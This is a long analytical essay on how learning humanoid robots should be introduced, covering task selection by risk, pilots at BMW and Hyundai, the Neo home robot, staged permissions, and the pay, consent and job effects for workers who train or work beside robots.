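An explicit discount for allowing recording would make the exchange clearer but could put pressure on poorer people to accept. If a robot cost $499 a month without recording for training and $299 with it, a wealthy household could easily pay the extra $2,400 a year for privacy. A disabled person on a low income, who needs the help more, might not be able to. The developer would then collect most of its intimate footage from the people least free to refuse. It could reduce the pressure by keeping the discount small, providing the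 same safety features and remote help at both prices, and never recording in bedrooms or bathrooms.

Under those conditions, an adult who lives alone can make a fair bargain. In a shared home, the owner gets the whole discount, but the robot also records flatmates, cleaners and dinner guests. The developer should train only on sessions in which everyone present has agreed, and discard the rest even if the owner has accepted the lower price.

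## Which tasks should a robot do first?

A family that agrees to have a learning robot at home has not agreed to every task it could do there. The same arm and policy might fold a towel, where a mistake leaves a crease, or carry a pan of hot oil, where a mistake could burn someone badly enough to need a skin graft. Developers cannot yet make mistakes rare enough, so the harm from those mistakes depends largely on which tasks the robot is given.

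### What makes a good first task

Engineers already have methods for judging part of a task's risk. ISO 13849, which defines the performance levels for protective stops, grades a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to it and whether they can avoid it. Failure mode and effects analysis, which carmakers use widely, adds a score for how likely someone is to detect a fault before it does damage. Van de Poel's conditions for experimental technology also cover whether the developer can reverse the harm and whether it needs the experiment to learn what it wants to know.

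Together these give six questions to ask about a task. How bad is the worst plausible outcome? Can anyone undo it? Who is within reach? Will somebody notice a failure in time? Can a person then step in? And what does the robot learn that it could not learn more safely elsewhere?

Companies tend to start from a different list. BMW Group says it looks for work that is monotonous, physically awkward or critical to safety. Those are good reasons to want a robot, but they describe the benefit when it works. A task that is dangerous for a person may also be dangerous for a robot to get wrong, so a developer needs both lists.

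The table applies the six questions to five tasks. The scores are illustrative and based on judgement, not measurement. A score of 2 favours an early start, 1 is mixed and 0 counts against it.

| | Sorting parts in a closed cell | Folding towels | Wiping a counter beside a child | Carrying hot soup | Lifting a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible outcome | Damaged part (2) | Pinched hand (1) | Blow to the eye (0) | Severe scald (0) | Fatal fall (0) |
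| Can anyone undo it? | Yes (2) | Yes, it heals (2) | Perhaps not (0) | Not fully (0) | No (0) |
| Who is within reach? | Nobody (2) | An adult who knows the robot (1) | A small child (0) | Anyone near the table (0) | The patient, throughout (0) |
| Will someone notice in time? | Often, at the next station (1) | Yes (2) | Rarely (0) | If the bowl tilts slowly (1) | If the grip slips slowly (1) |
| Can a person step in? | Yes, by stopping the cell (2) | Yes (2) | Hardly (0) | Hardly, as a sudden stop spills the soup (0) | Hardly, as the robot cannot let go (0) |
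| What does the robot learn? | Grasping, but little about homes (1) | Handling soft objects (2) | How children behave near it (2) | Little that cold water would not teach (0) | A lot, though a dummy teaches much of it (1) |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The total scores are of limited use because one advantage can make up for a serious danger. If a company gave learning ten times the weight of each other question, wiping the counter beside a child would score 20 and sorting parts only 19. It is safer to use the first five questions to exclude tasks, then choose among the rest by how much the robot would learn. A task that could cause permanent injury, with someone in reach and no realistic chance of intervening, should not be a first task, even if the robot would learn a lot from it.

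Many unsuitable first tasks can be made suitable by changing the conditions. Wiping the counter becomes about as safe as folding towels if the child is out of the kitchen. A robot can learn to carry soup by practicing with cold water in a plastic bowl, and nearly everything it learns about keeping the bowl level will still apply when the soup is hot.

Lifting a patient is harder to redesign because the load is a person. The task matters because nurses often injure their backs doing it, but hospitals can already use ceiling hoists, which don't need to learn. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. Evidence from gentler kinds of care doesn't help much here, because a robot could improve someone's mood by keeping them company and still be unable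 to hold their weight.

Giving robots dangerous jobs first protects workers only if nobody has to go in after a robot that falls over or gets stuck. Noble Machines, a Californian company, is developing a two-legged robot for construction sites, factories and mines. Its chief executive, Wei Ding, told Mint that working close to toxic chemicals or heavy machinery is very dangerous for people. But if a robot working beside a chemical tank gets stuck once a day and someone has to free it, using the robot may not reduce anyone's exposure by much.

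### BMW's body shop

Figure's pilot at BMW's Spartanburg plant closely matched the first column of the table. The Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, and conventional robots welded them. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) reports that over ten months Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, contributing to more than 30,000 cars.

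BMW chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines. Automated carts deliver nearly all the material there, so fewer people probably walk past. The company lists "additional barriers and partitions" among the things it learned from the pilot, so it may have strengthened the protection during the pilot.

The robot reached the production line in stages. BMW first assesses a robot on paper, then tests it in the manufacturer's laboratory on tasks from BMW's plants, then runs a short trial in a plant before the actual pilot. BMW involved its occupational safety staff early but does not mention an outside assessor in its accounts, so BMW itself seems to have decided that each step was safe, presumably with Figure's advice. This is normal in the United States, where no regulator has to approve a factory robot before it starts work, although the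 employer must keep the workplace safe and inspectors can check it later.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the robot did. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives three targets: loading three parts in 37 seconds within an 84-second cycle, placing all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and needing no human intervention during a shift. Figure published no results for any of these, as Assembly Magazine pointed out.

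The totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts means 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of operation. That is much slower than Figure's target of 84 seconds, but the robot may have spent a lot of time waiting for the line, so it may still have met the target.

The number of interventions matters more for safety, because resetting a robot may require someone to enter its cell. Over 1,250 hours, or 125 ten-hour shifts, two resets a shift would have meant about 250 entries, and those would have been the most dangerous part of the pilot. Besides a barrier to protect people outside the cell, the plant needs a safe way for people to enter it.

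BMW has since moved on to a more varied task. A newer robot, Figure 03, picks unsorted components out of large containers and places them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, as Torka describes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The parts shift in transit, so the robot cannot rely on their positions. It also has to keep its balance while pulling a heavy cart, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. A BMW spokesperson told the magazine that safety experts give early advice on clearances and spacing, and that the aim for now is to validate the task, not to announce how many robots will follow.

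Sorting parts is still a sensible second task, since a misplaced part is easy to move. But BMW changed the robot, the task and the area of the factory at the same time, so the earlier robot's hours in the body shop are only weak evidence about the new job.

In Germany, BMW is testing AEON, a 60 kg wheeled humanoid made by Hexagon, in battery assembly and component production. AEON can travel at 2.5 metres per second, ten times the reduced-speed limit in the ISO standards for industrial robots, and at that speed it has about 190 joules of kinetic energy. Wheels remove most of the danger of a fall, but the plant has to make sure the robot slows down well before it reaches anyone.

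### Agility's enclosures and Hyundai's schedule

Agility's robots also began behind barriers, including a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Agility has not published the safety assessment for that site, so it is unclear who decided that the cage was sufficient, though the employer is responsible for the workplace. Agility now wants to work without barriers, using a new model, Digit 5, which kneels when people come near. The hours that older robots spent in a cage are poor evidence that this will be safe, and they also come from a different machine.

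Hyundai has published the most detailed schedule. It owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use about 25,000 Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia factories. Atlas is practising in a replica of a car plant in Georgia, which opened fully in September 2026 after a pilot that began in June (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). There, the robot prepares materials and sorts parts into assembly order among car bodies, racks and workbenches. Researchers follow its movements on monitors (Korea JoongAng Daily, *From robot stunts to real work*).

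Atlas is due to start sorting parts in Hyundai's Georgia factory in 2028. Kia's Georgia plant will follow in 2029, according to eWeek's *Hyundai Plans 25,000 ‘Atlas’ Humanoid Robots for Factories by 2028*. Hyundai wants Atlas to assemble components by 2030 and later to take on heavy loads and other complex work. 권 (2026) reports in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* that these dates had not changed by the end of October.

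This is a good order by the criteria above. A worker can move a part that Atlas puts in the wrong slot, but a badly fitted component may leave the factory inside a car and go unnoticed until it fails. Heavy loads make the worst outcome more severe. Atlas can lift 50 kg, and a load that heavy releases about 490 joules if it falls one metre.

The schedule is less clear about who will decide that Atlas is ready. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) promises "process-by-process validation" and will begin with processes that have "proven safety and quality benefits", but it doesn't define proof or name an outside assessor in its announcement. The robot's maker, its first large customer and apparently its examiner all belong to the same group. Hyundai also wants to be able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028, so it will have spent a lot of money before Atlas has finished a year of regular work. This is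 a good reason to have someone outside the group check the validation, though it doesn't mean the validation will be careless.

Hyundai also advertises that most tasks take less than a day to teach. A factory should not expect to assess a new task's safety as quickly. A supervisor might teach Atlas to carry a gearbox in less than a day, but someone still has to work out what happens if the robot drops it.

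### What Neo may not do at first

Home robots are starting with restrictions on tasks too. 1X writes in *Neo Cooking with Nick* that cooking "won't be an immediate feature" for the first users of its Neo robot. The company wants Neo to gain experience with safer tasks before it handles sharp or hot objects. The accompanying video shows an earlier prototype seasoning and frying a steak. SMARTmania reports that cooking will be completely blocked at first, a slightly stronger claim than 1X's own pages support. In October 2025, 1X's order page mentioned no limit on cooking.

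Postponing cooking is the right decision, but 1X should say whether the block also applies when its own experts or owners control Neo remotely. A person controlled every movement in the steak video, so the hardware can evidently reach a hot pan when someone steers it there. Owners will be able to steer Neo themselves with a headset. If the block applies only to what the robot does by itself, an owner could still cook with it while away from home.

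Banning certain tasks also doesn't reduce the robot's strength or speed. 1X's specifications give Neo's hands a top speed of 8 metres per second, at which they carry about 1,000 times as much energy as at 250 millimetres per second. Neo's soft cover and low weight of 30 kg should make many impacts milder, and 1X lists a head-injury score below 250, compared with the limit of 700 for an average man in American crash tests. The specifications don't describe the impact on which that score is based. A developer can reduce the danger further by limiting the hands to a small fraction of their top speed while the robot folds laundry, which doesn't require high speed.

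1X is much less cautious about supervision. It advertises that owners can give Neo a list of chores, go out and come back to a cleaner space. Yet the robot sometimes falls over, and in an early press test it nearly fell while a person was controlling it to close a dishwasher. An empty home protects people from a falling robot, but nobody is there to notice a running tap or a smoking battery, so even a harmless list of chores needs somebody watching from a distance.

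### Factory first or home first?

Boston Dynamics, Agility and BMW's partners are starting in industry. Boston Dynamics chose car factories for Atlas because carmakers demand high levels of safety and reliability. It hopes to move on to food production and semiconductors. Factories have also used robots for a long time, and they have trained staff, fixed routines and someone whose job is to stop the line.

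1X is betting on the home instead. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Robot Report that humanoids still lack a huge amount of training data, and that this is easier to fix in the home than in the warehouse. Every home has different objects in different places, and those objects keep moving. A robot that loads the same three metal parts 30,000 times encounters little that is new.

BMW's experience supports both sides. The company found that movements learned in the laboratory transferred to the production line faster than it had expected. That is reassuring for safety, since the robot encountered little that was unexpected. But it also suggests that the factory resembled the laboratory, so the robot could learn less there about coping with unfamiliar places.

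Developers can still learn about the robot's body from factory work. At Spartanburg, the forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. When a forearm fails behind a barrier, the robot drops a piece of sheet metal, which is much less dangerous than spilling soup on a child. Joints wear out, parts overheat and network connections drop in any building, so developers can find many of these problems before the robot enters a home.

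An investor in 1X makes a stronger argument for starting at home. In EQT's *Meet NEO, the Robot Ushering In The Age of The Home Robot*, Ted Persson argues that Tesla and Waymo are the only surviving makers of autonomous vehicles because they collected data from day one. Even if data was decisive, which is debatable, the comparison doesn't support leaving a robot unsupervised in a house while it is still learning. Waymo gathered its early data with trained drivers behind the wheel, and Tesla relied on owners who were supposed to be ready to take over. The equivalent for a home robot is a person in the room ready to press the stop button, which 1X is not offering its customers.

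Developers have options besides factories and customers' homes, and they can use more than one. Figure has used a factory, videos of people doing chores, and rented homes. Its tests in the rented homes showed that the robot was not ready for customers, without any family having to live with it.

The best sequence is to test the robot's body and safety systems in factories, then expose it to varied conditions in rented and borrowed homes, and enter customers' homes last, with a short list of harmless tasks. This costs more than starting in homes and may also be slower, so a company that follows it could lose customers to a bolder rival.

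### A ladder of permissions

A developer can turn this sequence into a written set of permissions. The version proposed below applies to one task in one kind of place, so a robot might fold towels alone while still handling knives only in a closed cell.

| Step | Limits | Condition for moving up | Event that sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cell | Nobody enters until the robot is in a stable, safe state | Brakes, force limits and detection of people pass tests by someone outside the project, and near misses are rare enough | A failed stop or a part thrown over the barrier takes the robot out of service |
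| Shared space, constant supervision | Trained adults only, slow arms, no hot or sharp objects, one supervisor for each robot | Interventions are rare, and the robot reaches a safe state by itself in staged emergencies | Contact above the force limit, or an injury that only the supervisor prevented |
| Remote supervision | The same speed and force limits, approved rooms, no small children present | The robot asks for help before the operator spots a problem, and waits safely for an answer | A lost connection without a safe stop, or help that came too late |
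| Work alone | Only the tasks and conditions that it has mastered at earlier steps | None | Any injury, an untested policy update, a new home, or a change such as a baby who has learned to crawl |

The developer should set the numbers for "rare enough" beforehand.

Moving to remote supervision limits which accidents a supervisor can prevent. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs another second to react. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.2 metres in that time, far enough to hit anyone at the table. At 250 millimetres per second, it travels 30 centimetres. A remote operator can therefore catch slow mistakes, such as a tap left running, but the speed and force limits have to guard against fast ones. The operator also can't pull a trapped hand free if the robot's motors have failed.

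Companies will also want each operator to watch several robots, because otherwise the robots save little labour. Suppose an operator watches ten, and each needs help for two minutes an hour, at times independent of the others. When one robot needs help, the chance that at least one of the other nine needs it too is 1 − (29/30)^9, or about 26%. So at this step a robot has to be safe while it waits, which rules out tasks such as holding a full pan.

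Moving a robot back to an earlier stage should be routine. If every such move requires a meeting about the company's reputation, staff will find reasons to avoid it. A robot that receives a policy update could automatically spend a few days under closer supervision, as a pilot does after changing to a new aircraft.

BMW and Hyundai are on the first step or preparing for it, and Agility is trying to reach the second. 1X plans to start on the third and fourth steps, in customers' homes.

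### Learner drivers and junior doctors

Graduated driving licences work on the same principle. In most American states, a teenager first drives with an adult in the car, then alone but not late at night or with several young passengers, and finally without these restrictions. The limits target the conditions in which new drivers crash most.

Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared American states over two decades and found that strong graduated licensing programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes per head among 16-year-old drivers, but 12% more among 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may have waited until they were old enough to skip the restrictions, and others may have reached 18 with less practice in difficult conditions. If lack of practice was the cause, limits on a robot's tasks could also merely postpone a hazard. A robot should carry a lot of glass in a closed cell before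 it carries any near people.

The move from supervised to solo driving is the most dangerous part of learning to drive. Gershon and colleagues (2018) recorded the driving of 90 teenagers in Virginia and found that they were about eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months of driving alone as in their last three months with an adult. A supervisor prevents some mistakes and discourages others, so a clean supervised record can make a beginner look safer than they are. A robot is likely to look safer than it is for the same reason if its supervisor moves wine glasses out of its way.

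The way hospitals give trainees permission to work is a better model for robots than a driving licence, which lets its holder drive on almost any road. In a system that the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005, a trainee earns trust for one activity at a time, such as admitting a patient or inserting a chest drain. The trainee first watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with one close by, and finally alone.

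The evidence that closer supervision protects patients is mixed. Farnan and colleagues (2012) reviewed earlier studies and found that closer supervision was generally associated with better results for patients. But in a randomised trial at a Boston hospital, Finn and colleagues (2018) had a senior doctor join the daily rounds for every patient and found 91 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 108 without the extra supervision, a difference that could be due to chance. Junior doctors also spoke less when the senior doctor was there. Supervision probably helps most when the supervisor can see a mistake coming and has time to prevent it, which is more often true of a surgical incision than of a decision made on a ward round.

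A robot should have to do more than a person to earn each step, and should lose it more easily, because it differs from human learners in several ways. A 17-year-old learner driver who has never seen a wheelchair on a crossing will still stop for one, whereas a robot may respond to an unfamiliar object in a way that no test predicted. Junior doctors usually know when a case is beyond them and can explain what worries them, which a robot may be unable to do. A software update can also change a robot's behaviour overnight, and one robot's bad habit can spread to a thousand others.

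Human learners also have independent examiners. A driving school cannot issue a licence, and the hospital that trains a surgeon does not usually award the final qualification by itself. A robot's maker and its customer can currently decide between themselves whether the robot is ready to leave its cage, though both save money if they decide it is.

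## What happens to the people who teach robots or work beside them?

People who work beside a robot outside a safety cage usually had no say in whether it was ready. Other people helped train it, perhaps by steering it from another city or by wearing a camera while they sewed shirts. Both groups may lose work if the robot succeeds, and most of them find it harder to refuse to work with robots than customers do to refuse to buy them.

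### Remote operators and demonstrators

Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, says that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so people still operate the company's cleaning robots from a central location with help from AI, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*.

Operators can also work from another country. In 2025, the news site Rest of World reported that about 60 people in a Manila office monitored robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. Each operator watched around 50 robots, used a headset to take over when a robot dropped something, and earned $250 to $315 a month. At $300 a month, wages come to about $6 per robot, which gives employers a strong reason to send this work abroad.

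Headsets make some operators nauseous. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, adds that remote online work can expose people in developing countries to long hours, low pay and disturbing scenes. A tired operator can make a robot hit someone in a kitchen thousands of miles away, so rest breaks and a limit on robots per operator protect the public as well as operators.

Demonstrators can record movements without controlling a robot. In 2024, Tesla advertised for people to wear motion-capture suits and collect data for its Optimus robots. Fortune (2024) reported that applicants had to be between 5 ft 7 in and 5 ft 11 in tall and able to walk for more than seven hours a day.

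Much of this work now takes place in India. KJZZ's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a mock three-bedroom house that the data company Objectways has built in the southern city of Karur. A woman films herself chopping onions there, while young men use claws like a robot's to practise screwing lids onto bottles, about 100 times for each lesson. LatestLY's *A Camera on the Forehead for USD 3 an Hour* reports that one demonstrator records about 90 four-minute videos a day, or six hours of footage. A woman who films her housework for the same company says its app blares "hands not detected" when she gets it wrong.

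| Work | Place | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a motion-capture suit for Tesla, 2024 | United States | Up to $48 an hour |
| Steering shop robots, 2025 | Manila | $250 to $315 a month |
| Filming housework | Southern India | About $2.60 an hour |
| Packing aprons with a camera on | Karur | About $2.60 an hour for a few workers, nothing extra for most |
| Sewing with a camera on | Near Delhi | A carton of mango drink |

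Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in Karur six days a week for $90 a month, or roughly 43 cents an hour. She wore a camera at work three times and learned only from a reporter that the footage would train robots. A colleague who did similar work knew the purpose and received $2.60 an hour, which is good money by local standards.

### Cameras on the factory floor

Kirubakaran's experience seems to be common. The Guardian looked at six factories in five Indian states and found that workers received no separate pay for recordings that were later sold to technology firms, according to Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers' heads*. None of the seven firms the newspaper interviewed said it had asked workers directly for consent. Several said factory managers handled permission.

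The fullest account comes from openDemocracy, which interviewed 20 workers at two clothing factories near Delhi. Its report, republished by The Wire, covers a two-week trial in spring 2026 of head cameras from the start-up Egolab.AI. Managers gave various explanations for the cameras, including that customers would see the quality of the work and order more. Some tailors took out the memory cards, watched the clips on their phones and found that the cameras had also recorded their conversations. Several workers complained of heat and headaches.

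Egolab offered factories free productivity reports in return for the footage. One sample report classed 51% of idle time as socialising and described when workers from different stations had gathered. The same footage that could teach a robot to sew therefore gave managers a way to discipline the tailors. Egolab told factories that workers joined voluntarily and could withdraw at any time, but workers said supervisors kept telling them to put the cameras back on. The workers resisted by taking the cameras off so often that the footage became useless, and both factories dropped the trial.

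Dar reports in *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* that the people in the recordings often don't know who owns the footage. Indian law gives them little help for now, because most of the privacy provisions in the country's 2023 data law, including those on consent, don't take effect until mid-2027. Developers shouldn't wait until then. They could refuse footage unless they have consent directly from each worker, given out of the supervisor's hearing, and ban its use for ranking or disciplining anyone.

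### Training one's own replacement

"Who is going to pay us when we are replaced by robots?" a garment worker called Lalita asked the Guardian. She was worried about money, but she was also making a moral complaint. The complaint is that it is wrong to use a worker's skill to train a robot that will probably leave her worse off, unless she freely agreed to that purpose and receives a fair share of the gain. A tailor who loses her job because a better factory opens down the road has not necessarily been wronged in this way.

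An apprentice fills one job, often when the older worker retires, whereas a developer can copy a policy to any number of robots. This weakens the reply that workers have always trained their successors. Another reply is that one tailor's contribution is tiny. The Wire cites an estimate that robotics laboratories may buy between 100 million and one billion hours of footage over three years, so a single worker's refusal would not affect whether the robot arrives.

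That reply shows why individual consent is inadequate. Suppose 1,000 tailors are each offered $100 for recordings, and the resulting robot will later cost each of them $1,000 in wages. Each tailor does better by accepting, because one refusal won't stop the robot from being built. But if they all accept, each ends up $900 poorer. This may be why the market traders in Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) remained uneasy even though the company had told them about the risk and paid them 300 rupees (about $3) an hour. One tailor said it "doesn't feel okay", but that she was getting paid for now.

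Replacement by robots may also be further away than the workers fear. A $20,000 robot costs as much as 18 years of Kirubakaran's wages, not counting electricity and repairs. Objectways' chief executive doubts that robots will undercut Indian labour, and says his Indian clients want robots for jobs they cannot fill, such as tapping rubber trees. A more likely threat to Karur is a robotic factory in a richer country that takes over its orders.

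The complaint that workers are training their own replacements fits remote operators best. Every time they rescue a robot, they produce data that should reduce the need for future rescues. If improvements let one operator look after ten robots instead of one, the same number of robots will need only a tenth as many operators, and the number of robots would have to grow tenfold to keep all the operators employed.

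### What would be a fair return?

The simplest answer is to pay workers for the data they record. Three months of full-time recording at $2.60 an hour would bring in about $1,600, as much as Kirubakaran earns in 18 months. But the payment is based on the hours recorded and doesn't account for what the worker may lose years later.

Giving workers a share of the gains would match their loss more closely. Individual royalties are impractical because nobody can work out which tailor taught a robot to fold a collar. A developer could instead pay a small fee for each working robot into a fund for people in that trade. This would be hard to enforce, especially when tailors in India have taught robots that work in Ohio.

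Retraining helps some people. Hyman (2018) studied American workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, comparing applicants to a federal retraining programme whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient officials. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though the yearly advantage had faded by the end. The programme also supported their incomes while they studied. The Indian economist Amit Basole told NPR that he doubts India can retrain workers and move them into new occupations quickly enough.

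Bargaining before robots are introduced addresses the collective problem, because workers negotiate together while they can still withhold their recordings. Once a policy has learned from those recordings, a developer can hardly remove what it learned. A union can also combine the other remedies, for instance by asking for payment now and guaranteed retraining later. Most people who record data in India have no union to bargain for them.

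### The Hyundai union and Atlas

Hyundai's South Korean workers have a powerful union, and their 2026 dispute shows how much bargaining can achieve. On 22 January, soon after Hyundai announced its plans for Atlas, the union said it would not accept a single robot on production lines without a labour-management agreement (김, 2026, *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼*).

The union's economic argument was that a robot can work around the clock. Covering the same hours takes three workers at an average salary of 100 million won each, or about $204,000 a year in total, as BGR's *Hyundai Union Is Fighting Humanoid Robots Joining The Workforce* (2026) explains. Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026) reports that Atlas is priced at $130,000 and that Hyundai expects to earn this back within two years. Hyundai's estimate therefore implies smaller savings of about $65,000 a year, close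 to one worker's salary. Both figures are guesses because Atlas has not yet done a year of ordinary work.

In June, 92% of the Hyundai workers who voted authorised a strike, and their union demanded a veto over robots, according to *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026). The union also wanted a fixed salary for production workers, so that automation could not reduce their income by cutting their hours. After a partial strike in July, Hyundai replied that the Atlas robot would start only in the United States and that the current dispute was about pay and conditions (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). Hyundai was partly right, since the union was also seeking bonuses worth 30% of the previous year's net profit, but the demand for a fixed salary concerned both pay and robots.

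The union struck for 60 hours in total, including its first full-day strike in ten years. Industry estimates put the lost sales at 2.3 trillion won, about $1.7 billion. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* reports that the terms agreed on 25 August gave workers higher pay and large bonuses. Hyundai also promised to share information about new technology and respond to its effects jointly with the union, but none of the reported terms gives the union a veto. The two sides postponed the fixed salary for longer-term talks.

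Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers by 2028. The union has 39,638 members, so if a typical career lasts 35 years, more than 1,100 would retire each year. The workforce could therefore shrink without any dismissals, unless Hyundai hires more people than it has promised.

Members approved the deal with 61.5% of the votes cast, on a turnout of 78.6%, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports. That is 48% of all members. At an investor meeting the day after the tentative agreement, Hyundai did not say how many robots it would use or how much labour they would save. 김 (2026), in *'아틀라스' 상용화 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인*, suggests that the timing may have made the company reluctant to discuss this. The union will need those numbers for the promise to share information to be meaningful.

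In November, Hyundai still planned to start in Georgia, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026). The Korean union has therefore won money, information and time but has not settled whether Atlas may enter a Korean plant. The Georgia workers who will meet the robot first had no part in the talks.

### What earlier robots did to jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) is the best-known study of industrial robots and employment. The two economists compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of robots in each place, so they calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

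exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots that the industry added per thousand workers).

They also adjusted the second term for the industry's growth. If an industry employs 10% of an area's workers and gains 20 robots per thousand workers nationally, it adds 2 to the area's exposure. An American industry might buy robots because it is booming or struggling for other reasons, which would distort the comparison. The economists therefore used robot adoption by the same industries in five European countries to isolate the effect of improving technology.

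One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of local people with jobs by about 0.39 percentage points and local wages by about 0.77%. The estimated national reductions were smaller, at 0.2 percentage points for employment and 0.42% for wages, because cheaper goods benefited other areas. The national employment estimate is equivalent to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. The local estimates are firmer because the national ones depend on a model of trade.

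Studies of other countries found less harm to workers. Graetz and Michaels (2018) examined 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without clearly reducing total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing. Factory workers mostly kept their jobs, often with new tasks, but factories hired fewer young people. A Hyundai-style deal that protects current members could also reduce hiring of young people.

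Research on individual firms helps explain the disagreement. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots added workers, but their competitors shrank, and robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall. A company can therefore truthfully say that its robots created jobs even when workers at a competitor lose theirs.

These studies are not enough to predict how general-purpose robots will affect jobs. Most of the robots they cover were fixed arms in car plants and other factories, and the people they displaced could look for work in shops, warehouses and care homes. A robot that can work in all those places might leave fewer jobs to move to. It could also be so slow and unreliable that it displaces hardly anyone. Multiplying Hyundai's planned 25,000 robots by 3.3 lost jobs per robot gives about 83,000, but that estimate holds only if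 a humanoid sorting parts has the same effect on jobs as a welding arm did in 1999.

### Ageing workforces and new demand

Companies often argue that robots will fill jobs that nobody is available to do, and there is some evidence for this. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopt more robots, and that ageing accounts for about 35% of the differences in adoption between countries. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) used regional differences in robot subsidies to study Japanese nursing homes. They found that homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff.

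However, an ageing population does not prove that a particular job is impossible to fill. An employer that is short of workers may be able to find them by paying more. The Hyundai union also wanted a later retirement age, so at least some older workers hope to stay on. If a company says it needs robots because nobody applies, it should be able to show that it has tried offering better pay and lighter work.

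Koch, of Tau, argues instead that cheap robot cleaning will attract people who rarely or never hired a cleaner, so demand will grow and robots will not simply replace human cleaners. This is plausible, but cleaners could still lose work. If Tau sells 1,000 hours a week and 700 go to new customers, human cleaners could lose up to 300 hours. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley, doubts that these robots can yet do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. If he is right, cleaners have little to fear for now, but the robots will not create much new demand either.

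### Injuries in automated workplaces

Robots can make work safer by taking over the heaviest tasks. Gihleb and colleagues (2022) compared American areas and found that a typical increase in exposure to industrial robots (one standard deviation) reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. Areas with greater exposure also had more mental health problems and more drug- and alcohol-related deaths, perhaps because people had lost jobs.

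Deaths caused directly by robots are rare. Layne (2023) searched American records from 1992 to 2017 and found 41, mostly involving fixed robots and often during maintenance. Robots that move around and need frequent resets while they learn could expose more people to similar danger.

In warehouses, the more common problem is the pace of work. Amazon's mobile robots carry shelves to workers who used to walk to the shelves. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal reported that this raised some workers' picking quotas from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400. Reveal also obtained internal records for 150 warehouses and found that between 2016 and 2019 the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at sites with robots. Amazon disputed Reveal's reading of its safety record.

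Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found more mixed results in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, which compared injury reports from Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. Robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. If a conventional warehouse had two severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers, a robotic one would have 1.2 severe and 7.1 non-severe, raising the total from 6 to 8.3.

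The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Reveal counted an injury as serious if the worker needed time off or lighter duties, a definition that includes many strained backs and shoulders. Neither comparison is an experiment, and robotic warehouses may differ from others in size, age or the goods they handle. Still, the most likely explanation is that robots removed some hazards, such as falls, and that managers then used the time saved to demand more repetitions. Perlo and colleagues cite reports of more injuries after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots, and readers of such reports should check which kind of injury increased.

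A company can avoid the second problem by letting workers rest for some of the time saved. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks. Similar rules would make sense wherever a robot sets the pace of people's work.

### What co-workers can reasonably demand

People who work beside a learning robot should know what it is allowed to do, what it records and when its policy last changed. A notice that reads "updated last night, now lifts crates from the left" would give a packer much more information than a general safety certificate. The employer should provide this information before the shift and consult workers before the robot arrives. European Union law already requires employers to consult workers about the safety consequences of new technology.

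Training has to match the machine. A worker near a two-legged robot, for example, needs to know where to stand before pressing the stop button, because the robot may fall. Everyone within a robot's reach should be able to stop it without asking a supervisor, and the employer should not count the lost minutes against them. If workers have to free the robot or correct its mistakes, that is part of their job, and their quotas should allow for it.

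Workers should receive reports of near misses as well as injuries, including those from other sites whose robots run the same control policy. Workers can also report hazards that sensors miss, such as a colleague who has started to lean around the robot to save time. But they will report less if the employer also uses the robot's cameras to measure their idle time, so the employer should not use safety recordings in performance reviews.

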